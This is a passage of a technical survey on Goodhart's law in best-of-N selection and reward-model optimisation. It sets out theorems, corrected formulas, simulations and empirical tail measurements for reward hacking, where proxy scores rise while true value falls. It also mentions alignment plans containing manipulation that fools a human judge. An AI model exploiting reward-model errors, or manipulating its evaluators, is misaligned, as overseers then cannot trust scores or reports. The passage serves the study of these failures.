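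Nobody knows how heavy the tail of V is for alignment plans, so Thomas and Kwa recommend making the rating error light-tailed, which is safe whether the tail of V is heavy or light. They write that, to the extent that the model is accurate, a large part of alignment comes down to finding a judge of plans that has light-tailed errors and is not itself dangerous. By their second theorem, the errors must be somewhat lighter-tailed than exponential for quality to rise without limit regardless of the tail of V.

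The model idealises the rating as well as the search. The rater has to use an open-ended scale, such as an estimate of how much good the plan would do, because a mark out of ten cannot equal an unbounded V plus an independent error. The more serious assumption is that the error is independent of V, and readers doubted this most. Thomas and Kwa doubted it too. They expected ambitious plans to vary more in quality and to be harder to judge, though they noted that some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check. They therefore allowed that a developer could justify such a scheme in another way, either by giving a reason to think that training on ratings differs importantly from conditioning on high ones, or by explaining why the dependence between error and quality should help.

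## Picking the best of many when true value is bounded, 2024 to 2026

An answer to a maths problem is either right or wrong, so its true value, V, has a maximum, however high the answer scores. Kwa and colleagues' theorem that average V grows without limit when errors are light-tailed applies only if V has no maximum. If V has one, any part of the score above that maximum must come from error, even when the error is normally distributed. An extreme score can then indicate only where V lies within its range.

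### A uniform true value and three kinds of error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several cases, starting with a true value V spread evenly between 0 and 1. They measure the error by ε, the standard deviation of the error divided by the standard deviation of V. A correlation of 0.9 between proxy score and true value means ε = 0.48.

With an exponential error of rate λ, average V levels off once the threshold passes 1, because every answer then needs a positive error to pass. It stays at

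1 − 1/λ + 1/(e^λ − 1)

The paper gets the scaling of λ wrong. A variable spread evenly over [0, 1] has standard deviation 1/√12, so the error's standard deviation should be ε/√12. An exponential error has standard deviation 1/λ, so λ should be √12/ε. The paper instead sets λ = 1/(ε√12), which makes the error 12 times too large. At a correlation of 0.9, the correct plateau is 0.86, not 0.55, and selection reaches it at the top 14% of scores, not the top 75%.

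The table uses the correct scaling and compares three errors with the same variance. In each row, the correlation across the whole population is 0.9, and V averages 0.5 before selection.

| Error | Average V in the top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Exponential | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Power law (α = 2.5) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang pair normal errors only with a normal V, so their work does not cover the first row. The last row shows the pattern they found for power-law errors, in which average V rises and then falls back towards 0.5. At the top 10%, the three rows are nearly equal, with the power law slightly ahead.

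Based on the power-law case, they suggest a rule of thumb of selecting at least a fraction ε of the candidates. At a correlation of 0.9, that means selecting at least about the top half, which is much too cautious here. In the last row, average V is highest for the top 10%, and it is still higher for the top 1% (0.78) than for the top 48% (0.75).

### Why the correlation among top scorers turns negative

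El-Mhamdi and Hoang judge a measure by the correlation between U and V among the answers that pass the threshold. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if this correlation goes to zero as the threshold rises, and a strong one if it turns negative.

The sign depends on how far answers overshoot the threshold. An answer with true value v needs an error of at least t − v. For a power-law error, the expected overshoot is proportional to the error needed, so that

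E[U | U > t, V = v] = t + (t − v)/(α − 1)

With α = 2.5 and a threshold of 3, worthless answers that pass have an average score of 5, while perfect answers that pass average 4.3. Only a small share of worthless answers pass, but those that do tend to score further above the threshold. Among the answers that pass, higher scores therefore go with lower true values. An exponential error exceeds the amount needed to pass by 1/λ on average, whatever V is, so the correlation is exactly zero. A normal error exceeds that amount by less when the amount is larger, so the correlation stays positive.

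The correlation can get as low as −1/2 when α is near 3, the errors are small, and the threshold is just above the highest score an answer could reach with the smallest possible error. As the threshold rises further, the correlation returns to zero because the differences in overshoot become far larger than the differences in V.

Selected answers can still be better than average when the correlation is negative. In the power-law row of the table, for example, the top 0.01% average 0.56. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call further optimisation harmful in this situation. It is worse than stopping earlier, but no worse than not selecting at all, as long as the error is independent of V.

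A correlation near zero is even harder to interpret. Suppose V and the error are both normal and their sum, the score, has an overall correlation of 0.9 with V. The correlation is 0.54 among the top 1% of scores and 0.36 among the top millionth. It keeps falling towards zero because the top scores lie closer and closer together, yet average V rises in proportion to the threshold. If V is uniform and the error is exponential, the correlation among top scores is zero and average V no longer rises. Both cases count as weak Goodhart, so average V is more useful than the correlation.

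El-Mhamdi and Hoang also let both terms follow power laws, so V no longer has a maximum. If V has the heavier tail, the correlation among top scorers tends to 1. If the error has the heavier tail, their formula gives a negative correlation only when the tail exponents differ by more than 1, though they state the result without this condition. When the exponents differ by less than 1, the correlation stays positive as it shrinks to zero. The same margin of 1 appeared in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues for heavy-tailed errors.

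Even with a wide margin, the decline can come very late if V has no maximum. In one of their examples, the tail exponents are 6 for V and 2.5 for the error, and ε is 1/256. The negative correlation appears only around the top 1 in 4 million, whereas selection under the rule of thumb would have stopped at the top 1 in 256.

### What an extreme score reveals about a bounded V

Gui and colleagues replaced the separate cases with one theorem in October 2026. Suppose that V has a limited range, that the error is independent of it, and that the tail slope of the error approaches a limit λ*, which may be zero or infinite. As the score t grows, then,

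E[V | U = t] → E[V · e^(λ*V)] / E[e^(λ*V)]

The right-hand side is the average of V after an exponential tilt of strength λ*. If λ* is zero, it is the ordinary average of V. If λ* is infinite, it stands for the maximum of V. For values of λ* in between, it is a plateau between the ordinary average and the maximum. If V is uniform, this plateau matches the formula for the exponential error.

The proof uses the same ratio as Dawid's, f_X(t − v)/f_X(t). The logarithm of this ratio is the integral of the tail slope from t − v to t. Because V is bounded, the interval between t − v and t has bounded length, and for large t the slope is close to λ* throughout it. The ratio therefore tends to e^(λ*v) uniformly over all possible v, so the proof doesn't need Dawid's extra condition on large values of V.

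When answers are either right or wrong, the calculation is exact at every score. Let V be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A score of t multiplies the odds that an answer is right by f_X(t − 1)/f_X(t). If half of all answers are right, the chance that an answer with a given score is right is as follows.

| Error | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | 92% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
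| Laplace (scale 1) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t (scale 1, 3 degrees of freedom) | 75% | 60% | 51% | 50% |

When the error is Laplace with scale 1, any score above 1 multiplies the odds that an answer is right by e, which turns even odds into a 73% chance. This plateau depends on the scale of the error and on the share of answers that are right to begin with. It is 62% with scale 2 and even odds, and 23% with scale 1 when only a tenth of the answers are right. If a reward model has Laplace errors, its top-scoring answer to a hard question can therefore be wrong most of the time, however many answers people sample.

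*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) describes best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If errors are independent of V, the two groups' scores have the same tail, shifted one unit higher for right answers. Far out, this shift multiplies the height of a normal tail by an ever larger factor, so right answers nearly always win. For an exponential tail the factor is constant, so they win a fixed share of the time. For a power law it approaches 1, so they win only in proportion to their share of the samples. They can do worse than that only if the errors depend on V, for example if the scores of wrong answers vary more.

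To find out which case applies, Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the fraction of wrong answers that score above t against t. A wrong answer has V = 0, so its score is all error. With a normal error the curve keeps getting steeper, with an exponential error it approaches a straight line of slope −λ*, and with a heavy-tailed error it flattens out. The plot needs only a sample of graded answers, but it can't show what the curve does beyond the highest score in the sample.

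### Best-of-N as an average over ranks

The theorem concerns a given score, while best-of-N fixes the number of draws. To connect them, let u be an answer's rank in the population, from 0 to 1, and let c(u) be the average true value of answers at that rank. Gui and colleagues call c the calibration curve and write it as Q.

Since the winner's rank has density N · u^(N−1), the winner's average true value is

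A(N) = ∫₀¹ c(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

The calibration curve therefore determines the result for every N. If c(u) = u, for example, then A(N) = N/(N + 1).

The gain from one more draw is easier to interpret. A new draw matters only if it beats the current winner, and in that case the average true value moves along the calibration curve from the old winner's rank to the new one's. It crosses a given rank u if all N earlier draws are below u and the new one is above it, which has probability u^N · (1 − u). Adding up the changes in c at all the ranks crossed gives

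A(N + 1) − A(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N · (1 − u) · c′(u) du

The weight u^N · (1 − u) is never negative, so more draws can lower the expected result of best-of-N only if the calibration curve falls somewhere. The curve never falls when the errors are log-concave and independent of V, so with such errors more draws never lower the expected result.

Gui and colleagues prove that log-concavity of the error is exactly the condition that keeps the calibration curve from falling, whatever the distribution of V. For every smooth enough error that is not log-concave, the curve falls somewhere for some V with only two possible values. Chambers and Healy had worked in the other direction, starting from V and finding a troublesome error.

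The curve of A(N) also can't have more turning points than the calibration curve. The argument resembles Descartes' rule of signs, under which a polynomial can't have more positive roots than sign changes among its coefficients. If the calibration curve rises to a single peak and then falls, increasing N shifts the weight towards the falling part, so once an additional draw stops helping, no later draw will help either. A developer can then stop at the first N where another draw doesn't help, knowing that this N is the best. This rule can fail when results are averaged over many questions, because the averaged curve can have several peaks if easy questions peak at a low rank and hard ones at a high rank.

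### Defects in the top slice

The weight u^N · (1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so best-of-N mainly tests the top 1/N of scores. A defect confined to a much smaller top fraction is almost undetectable. Suppose two calibration curves agree except in the top fraction δ of scores. The winner falls in that fraction with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is at most Nδ. Gui and colleagues conclude that the two best-of-N results can differ by at most that probability times the range of V.

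Take a reward model with c(u) = u, except that every answer in the top 0.1% is worthless. The average over all answers drops from 0.5 to 0.499, which no ordinary benchmark would notice. For best-of-N the result becomes

A(N) = N/(N + 1) · 0.999^(N+1)

This is 0.90 at N = 10 and 0.89 at N = 100, but 0.37 at N = 1,000. It drops sharply as N approaches 1/δ. The best N is much lower, about 31, because the ordinary gains are tiny by then and a 3% chance of landing in the bad slice is enough to cancel them.

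A rare heavy-tailed fault has the same effect. Suppose errors are normal except in one answer in 100,000, where a bug adds a heavy-tailed error. Up to N = 1,000, the bug can change the expected result by at most 1% of the range of V. But the tail slope of the combined error goes to zero however rare the bug is, because at extreme scores the bug has affected nearly every answer. With enough draws, average V therefore returns to its ordinary level, whereas it would have approached its maximum without the bug.

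Gui and colleagues conclude that no curve measured with up to K answers per question can rule out a later decline, since a defect far above rank 1 − 1/K would leave the curve practically unchanged. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested. Doing so would require independent evidence about the error's tail.

### How many draws the limits take

The three limits also differ in how quickly best-of-N approaches them. For Student-t errors with ν degrees of freedom, the average of V at a high score t exceeds its ordinary average by about (ν + 1) · Var(V)/t. With half of the answers right and ν = 3, the excess is one percentage point at a score of 100, as in the table. The winning score grows like N^(1/ν), so the excess for best-of-N shrinks like N^(−1/ν), which is faster when the tail is heavier (smaller ν). At N = 512, N^(−1/ν) is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and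 0.81 for ν = 30.

The peak of A(N) also depends on ν. For an error of scale σ, the tail slope rises much as it does for a normal error up to σ√ν, then falls. Scores start to lose information about V at roughly that point. If the range of V is small compared with σ√ν, the best N is about one over the probability that a standard Student-t variable with ν degrees of freedom exceeds √ν. This gives 4, 11 and 26 draws for ν = 1, 3 and 5. When half of the answers are right, exact calculations at two quite different noise levels give 5, 11 and 22 to 24. More noise mainly lowers the peak and hardly changes the best N.

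With an exponential tail, best-of-N reaches its plateau quickly because the tilt is exact once the winning score is far enough into the tail, and the chance that none of the N draws gets that far shrinks geometrically as N grows.

With normal errors, the gains continue but get very expensive. A perfect grader fails only if all N answers are wrong, which for 64 answers that are each right half of the time has probability 2^(−64). A reward model with a normal error of standard deviation 1 still picks a wrong answer 7.5% of the time at N = 64 and 2% of the time at N = 4,096. For large N, the failure rate falls roughly like

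e^(−√(2 log N)/σ)

Yano and colleagues describe the rate for an imperfect grader as polynomial in N. This is true if the scores of correct answers vary more than those of wrong answers. If the two sets of scores vary equally, as they do with independent errors, the paper's formula agrees with the expression above, which falls more slowly than any power of N.

A continuous V approaches its maximum even more slowly. For a uniform V and normal errors, the remaining gap is about σ/√(2 log N). Halving the gap requires quadrupling log N, for example by going from 100 draws to 100 million.

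### 162 synthetic tests

Gui and colleagues checked the theory by simulation, combining three distributions of V (uniform, binary and normal) with nine kinds of error and six correlations between 0.5 and 0.95. For each of the 162 combinations, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 answers and followed best-of-N up to N = 512. They counted a downturn only if the drop from the peak to N = 512 was statistically significant after allowing for the choice of peak.

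The uniform V, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, most closely matches the theorem's assumptions. With this V, neither normal nor Laplace errors ever produced a downturn, and the Laplace curves mostly levelled off. Student-t errors with ν = 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 each produced a downturn at all six correlations. Results were mixed with ν = 10, and with ν = 30 the curves kept rising up to 512.

In theory, average V returns to its ordinary level with ν = 30, just as it does with ν = 2.5. Up to 512 draws, however, an error with ν = 30 is hard to distinguish from a normal error. In practice, therefore, whether an error is mathematically heavy-tailed matters less than whether its tail slope begins to decrease at scores that selection reaches.

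With a higher correlation, the downturn began at a larger N and was smaller, but it still occurred. For ν = 2.5, the peak moved from N = 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to only N = 32 at 0.95, and the drop by N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of V. For ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at N = 128 and the drop was only 0.02. A better reward model therefore lets its users choose a larger N before the downturn begins.

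A downturn appeared in 24 of the 54 cells for the uniform V, 28 of 54 for the binary V and 17 of 54 for the normal V. The normal V has no maximum, and its tail can compete with the error's over some range of N. One of the nine kinds of error was proportional to V and so not independent of it. The simulations show that the limits are visible at realistic values of N. They don't show which kind of error real reward models have, because Gui and colleagues chose the errors themselves.

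### The second rise under log-normal errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang reported one result that doesn't fit this pattern. They had no theorem for a uniform V and log-normal errors, so they computed average V numerically. As the threshold rose, average V went up, came down and then went up again, to a higher level than before. They compared this to "double descent", in which a machine-learning model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. They warned that their computations were sometimes noisy.

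Such a rise cannot last. If the logarithm of the error has mean 0 and standard deviation s, the tail slope at x is

(1 + log(x)/s²)/x

which goes to zero as x grows. By the theorem of Gui and colleagues, average V must return to 0.5.

The slope also limits where a second rise could begin. It peaks at x = e^(1−s²), which is below 2.72 for every s, and then falls. Since V is at most 1, a score above 3.72 requires an error above 2.72, where the slope is falling. As the score increases in this range, low true values become more likely relative to high ones, so average V can only fall. This holds whether we condition on an exact score or on a score above a threshold.

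The reported rise is probably caused by rounding. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compute the chance of a large error by subtracting a number very close to ½ from ½. The result becomes zero in ordinary computer arithmetic once the true probability falls below about 10^(−16). Answers with a low V need the largest errors, so their chances round to zero first. Only the best answers then remain in the computed average, which pushes it up towards 1. As a check, El-Mhamdi and Hoang replaced the uniform V with 10,000 evenly spaced values and got similar curves, but this doesn't remove the rounding in the tail of the error.

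### Limits on the proxy score

Another line of work limits how high the winning proxy score can get. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, dated August 2026, assumes that for some positive K and θ

P(|U| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · e^(−(t/K)^θ)

A normal score satisfies the tail assumption with θ = 2 and an exponential score with θ = 1, while values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was before. The paper combines this limit with the tail assumption to show that the winner's average score exceeds the ordinary average by at most order (log N)^(1/θ). For θ = 1/2, squaring the number of draws roughly quadruples the bound.

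The assumption excludes power-law and lognormal distributions because their tails are too heavy for any θ. With a power-law tail of exponent α, the winning score grows like N^(1/α), which is faster than any power of log N.

Even where the bound holds, it limits only the sum of V and the error. Suppose that half of the answers are right and that the error has the tail function e^(−√t) (θ = 1/2). With 64 draws, the top answer typically scores about 20, and an answer with that score is right 53% of the time. With 4,096 draws, the top answer typically scores about 75, and the chance that it is right falls to 52%. The proxy score stays within its bound throughout, but almost all of its increase is error.

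## When error depends on true value, 2023 to 2026

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that the error is independent of V. Thomas and Kwa first posted their theorems in 2023. Leo Gao, who had led the work on reward model overoptimization, commented at the time that he thought catastrophic Goodhart was much more likely to come from error that depends on what people care about than from heavy-tailed error that is independent of it.

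A reviewer on the forum LessWrong later made the same objection with examples. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, but it may fail in others. Smiles on human-looking faces are a fair sign of happiness today, but they would not be in a world where lifelike dolls far outnumber people. An expert can usually judge a plan for aligning AI fairly well, unless the plan contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In both cases, the large errors occur in particular kinds of outcome, so independent random noise is a poor model of them.

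Thomas and Kwa replied to this kind of criticism that they had meant to isolate the independent case. Other researchers had already formalised how optimising for one goal can damage another, and Thomas and Kwa thought it more interesting that selection can fail even when the error is independent of V. In their later paper, Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and V explains why true reward fell in Gao's experiments, since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. They also warn that their theorem for light-tailed errors becomes false if the independence assumption is weakened in the obvious ways. Without independence, selection can also do worse than a random pick.

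### Correlated normal terms

The simplest kind of dependence is a correlation between two normal terms. Majka and El-Mhamdi give V variance a, the error variance b, and the two a covariance c, with both averages at zero. For large thresholds t,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The fraction is the covariance of V and the score, divided by the variance of the score. When c = 0, this is the usual split for normal distributions.

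A negative correlation between true value and error can make true value rise faster than the score. If a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1.5, for example, the fraction is 1.25. Better answers tend to have negative errors in this case, so an answer has to be very good to score well.

This dependence can also reverse the effect of selection. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.5/2, so true value falls by a quarter of a point on average for each additional point of score. Each additional unit of V lowers the error by 1.5 on average, so better answers tend to get lower scores.

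Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that a is larger than b. The covariance c can't exceed √(ab) in size, which is then less than a, so a + c is always positive and average V grows without limit. They show that the correlation between V and the score among the selected answers still goes to zero for any covariance, and they call this combination "benign" Goodhart. Their proof covers only jointly normal terms with a above b. They conclude more broadly in their abstract that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both terms are light-tailed, but this fails for other light-tailed pairs.

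A developer could at least notice this kind of failure early. In the example with the falling V, the correlation between score and true value is −0.35 across the whole population, so a modest sample of graded answers would show that higher scores tend to go with lower true value.

### Unbiased errors that favour the worst answers

Other failures cannot be detected this way. If the error averages zero at every value of V, it has no covariance with V, and the score correlates positively with true value in the population. Thomas and Kwa constructed an example of this kind in which selection still drives average V to minus infinity.

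V has the Laplace density e^(−|v|)/2. When V is zero or more, there is no error. When V is negative, the error is plus or minus v² − v, with equal odds. An answer with V = −10 therefore scores either 100 or −120. An answer can reach a score of 100 in two ways:

1. V is at least 100, which has probability e^(−100)/2.
2. V is −10 or lower and the error is positive, which has probability e^(−10)/4, or about 1 in 90,000.

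The second way is so much more common that practically every answer above 100 is terrible, with an average V of −11. At lower thresholds selection can look harmless:

| Threshold | Average V above it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | −1.3 |
| 9 | −3.9 |
| 100 | −11 |

For any single value of V, the error takes at most two values, so its conditional tail is as light as possible. Over the whole population, however, the errors are heavy-tailed, and the probability of an error above x falls roughly like e^(−√x). If the same errors were independent of V, average V would rise and then return to 0. Because they depend on V, average V instead falls without limit. Similar examples exist for any V that has a finite average and no lower limit, because one can replace v² − v with a function that grows faster.

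The errors in this example get larger as V gets worse, so an auditor could find the problem by measuring their variance at each level of quality. Thomas and Kwa left it as an exercise to find a version in which the variance never exceeds 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that such a version exists. In their example −V is exponential, and the error has average 0 and the same variance ε² at every value of V. Only the shape of its tail changes. At true value v, the chance of an error above x falls like x^(−α), with

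α = 3 + 1/(1 − v)

The exponent is 4 for the best answers, which have V = 0, and approaches 3 as V gets worse. The worst answers therefore have the heaviest tail, and average V again goes to minus infinity.

Average V falls extremely slowly as the threshold rises. The weight on v at a threshold of t is roughly e^v · t^(−1/(1 − v)), with t measured in units of the error's scale. As v falls, the first factor shrinks, because very bad answers are rare, and the second grows, so the weight peaks near v = 1 − √(log t). A threshold a million times the scale of the error lowers average V only to about −3 or −4, from −1 before selection, and reaching −10 takes a threshold of about e^100. The theorem shows that an error with the same mean and variance at every level of quality guarantees nothing in the limit, but this example would do limited harm at scores anyone could reach.

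Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed case goes wrong much sooner. V is exponential with mean 1, and the chance that the error exceeds x, given V = v, is

exp(−v · ((x/η)^α − 1)) for x above η

Large errors are therefore far more likely when V is close to zero. Averaged over V, the error follows a power law with exponent α. Among answers that score above a high threshold t, the average V is about (η/t)^α, which falls toward zero, the lowest value V can take, as t rises. With η = 1 and α = 2, answers that score above 100 have an average V of about 0.0001. If the error had the same tail but were independent of V, that average would stay near 1.

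Here a lighter error tail lowers average V. With α = 3, average V above 100 is a hundred times smaller still. This doesn't contradict the results for independent errors, because raising α in this formula lightens the tail overall but also makes any given large error stronger evidence that V is close to zero.

### The widest error wins

Even when errors are normal, the worst answers can get the highest scores if the spread of the error depends on V. Gui and colleagues prove this for a V with a limited range and an error that is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ(v) when V = v. Their result, which they call "scale beats shift", is that if σ is continuous and largest at a single value of v, the average V at a score of t tends to that value as t grows.

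The reason is visible in the log density of a score t at true value v, which is, up to a constant,

−t²/(2σ(v)²) + t·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − log σ(v)

The first term grows like t² and depends on v only through the spread. The second term grows only like t and depends on v directly. When the spread is the same everywhere, the first term is the same for all answers and the second favours high V, as in the independent theorem for bounded V. When the spread varies, the first term outweighs the other terms as t grows.

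Suppose that half of all answers are right and that scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for right answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. An answer with a score of 2 then has a 67% chance of being right. The chance falls to 14% at a score of 4 and to 0.07% at a score of 6. If the error were independent of whether the answer was right, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, a score of 6 would be almost conclusive evidence of a right answer.

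An error proportional to the true value has the same effect. If the true value V ranges from −2 to 1 and the score is V·(1 + Z), where Z is normally distributed, the scores vary most at V = −2. Selecting for higher and higher scores then converges on the worst answers.

Gui and colleagues tested the result in simulations with the same uniform V and six correlations as their other tests. When the error was widest for the worst answers (7.4 times as wide as for the best), the true value of best-of-N's choice had started to fall by N = 512 at four of the six correlations. The largest drop from the peak was 1.94 standard deviations of V, which left best-of-N below random selection. One of the failing proxies ranked 82.8% of answer pairs correctly. When they reversed the pattern, so that the best answers had the widest errors, true value was highest at N = 512 for all six correlations.

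More generally, selection favours whichever values of V carry the widest error. Gui and colleagues show this for right and wrong answers. Selection favours the group whose error has the heavier tail, or the larger spread if the tails have the same shape. It favours the group with the higher true value only if the spreads are equal too. In Thomas and Kwa's first example and in the two heavy-tailed ones, the worst answers had the widest errors. But large errors do no harm in the limit if the best answers have them, so a developer needs to know where the errors are large as well as how large they are. The reviewer's example of manipulative alignment plans is a natural case of very large errors at low V.

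Kwa and colleagues give an example in which many values of V tie for the widest error. V is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. They state that average V tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but the limit is 1. Within the range, the density of V at a score of t is proportional to

e^(tv/4) · e^(−5v²/8)

and the first factor pushes V ever harder towards the top of the range. Answers outside the range have to earn the whole score themselves, which is far less likely when t is large.

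The main point survives the correction. If the error had variance 4 at every V, the normal split would put average V at 2 for a score of 10, and average V would keep rising with the score. In the example, where most of the extreme answers have no error, average V is 0.56 at that score and cannot exceed 1 in the limit. Measuring some answers more accurately therefore makes selection less effective, because very good answers no longer get the large positive errors that would give them the highest scores. Average V falls from 0.87 at a score of 2 to 0.29 at a score of 4 before it starts to climb towards 1.

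### Right answers against wrong ones

Yano and colleagues apply the same idea to their contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

The direction of the curve at small N depends on something different from its direction at large N. Two draws give a better result than one exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half of the time. For normal scores this means that right answers have the higher average. At large N the spreads take over, which gives four patterns:

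| Higher average score | Wider spread | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

Yano and colleagues call the third pattern reward hacking. It is the dangerous one, because someone who tested only at small N would expect more sampling to help.

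Accuracy improves quickly with the number of draws, N, when right answers have a wider spread than wrong ones. If the right answers' spread is r times that of the wrong answers, the failure rate falls like N^(−(r² − 1)), apart from more slowly changing factors. If r = 1.5 and right answers also have the higher average, ten times as many draws divide the failure rate by at least about 18.

To estimate where the third pattern turns, Yano and colleagues use the fact that the largest of N normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log N). Writing R for right and W for wrong, they set the two maxima equal:

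μ_R + σ_R√(2 log N) = μ_W + σ_W√(2 log N)

and solve for N:

N* = exp((μ_R − μ_W)² / (2(σ_W − σ_R)²))

If the averages differ by 2 and the standard deviations by 0.5, N* is e^8, or about 3,000. N* is very sensitive to the difference in standard deviations. With the averages still 2 apart, it falls to about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 1, and rises to about 80 trillion if they differ by 0.25.

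As Yano and colleagues note, N* marks the point where wrong answers catch up, not the best number of draws. The two numbers can be very different. In one example, right answers have scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, wrong answers have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and there are equal numbers of each. N* is again about 3,000, but accuracy peaks at 87% near N = 25 and drops to about 72% by N = 3,000. Accuracy falls because an answer is most likely to be right at a score of 3.6, and the winning score usually exceeds that within a few dozen draws.

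In their simulations with normal scores, Yano and colleagues found all four patterns where the theory predicted them and report that N* agreed well with the best N. The example above shows that this agreement can't hold for all means and spreads.

They also used six reward models to score real answers to problems from three mathematics sets and one programming set. The data covered 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. In the three settings for which they report detailed statistics, right answers always had the higher average score. Wrong answers had the larger variance in all three settings for five of the six reward models. In about 71% of individual cases, right answers had a higher average and wrong answers had a larger variance, which is the condition for reward hacking when scores are normally distributed.

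That figure probably overstates the danger. On the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail under all six reward models. Much of their extra variance therefore came from very low scores, which are never the highest in a sample. The normal approximation was also rough. For the reward model RAMO, on one set of problems, the scores of right answers passed a test of fit to a normal distribution in 47% of cases, and to a skewed version of Student's t in 81%.

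Even where the condition holds, the turning point N* can be too large to reach in practice. On GSM8K, RAMO gave right answers an average score of −2.8 and wrong ones −4, with variances of 0.49 and 1.4. Taken at face value, these figures put N* at about 22. For a small Skywork reward model on harder problems, the averages were −0.93 and −4.2 and the variances 9.6 and 11, which puts N* above 10^48. For the four reward models with full results up to N = 8,192, overall accuracy was still rising at that point.

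Yano and colleagues turned the formula into a stopping rule that needs no graded answers. After at least 32 draws, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the component with the higher mean as the right answers. It stops sampling if the other component is wider and the estimated N* is no larger than the number of draws so far. The rule would fail when wrong answers have the higher mean and right answers have the wider spread, because accuracy then recovers at large N, but only 1.4% of cases are like this.

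With the small Skywork model and a budget of 8,192 draws, the rule used 28% fewer draws and left overall accuracy at 37.3%. In the cases with reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.8% at N = 32 to 3.7% at N = 8,192 without the rule. With the rule it fell to 7.9%, so stopping early prevented only about a third of the loss. The largest gain in overall accuracy among the four models was from 34.3% to 35.0%. So far the rule has mainly saved computation, as one would expect if N* often comes well after the peak.

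## Tests on real reward models, 2022 to 2026

Finding out what errors real reward models make at high scores requires many answers whose true value is known, and human ratings are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model instead of human raters.

### A reward model in place of human raters

The stand-in, called the gold model, had 6 billion parameters. It scored both answers in 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions and always labeled the higher-scoring one as better. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters then learned from these labels. V is the gold model's score in this design, so it can be computed for any number of answers.

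When Gao and colleagues selected answers by proxy score, or trained a model on it, V rose at first and later fell. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 at N = 1,000 and 10 at N = 60,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that average V, measured from its level without selection, follows

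d · (a − b·d) for best-of-N, and d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

with different constants a and b for each method and reward model. They chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000.

Under that formula, V peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. For example, a curve that peaks at N = 19 returns to its starting level at about N = 8,100 and then drops below it. Errors that are independent of V can never push average V below its starting level, whatever the shape of their tails. So if the formula still holds beyond d = a/b, the errors must depend on V.

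Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their curves turned down later. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but V peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

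According to Gao and colleagues, ordinary noise makes the constant a smaller than the slope of the proxy score, as in the normal split. They linked the constant b mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

### The 2024 tail measurements

A heavy-tailed error could also have made V fall. Kwa and colleagues tested this possibility on two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words). Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

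They judged the tails partly from probability plots, which compare the sorted scores with the values expected from a normal or an exponential distribution. They also used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tail is a power law with exponent α, the estimate settles near 1/α over a range of k.

The OpenAssistant scores looked normally distributed. Starling's scores for the Llama texts did too, apart from a longer lower tail, and their Hill estimate never stabilized. Starling's scores for random tokens were less clear, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and a Hill estimate of about 0.20 at the highest scores, which would correspond to α = 5.

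That 0.20 is weak evidence of a power law. The Hill estimator gives about 0.13 for the top 1% of a large sample from a standard normal distribution, and 0.21 after subtracting 1 from every value. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so a normal distribution could easily have produced the result.

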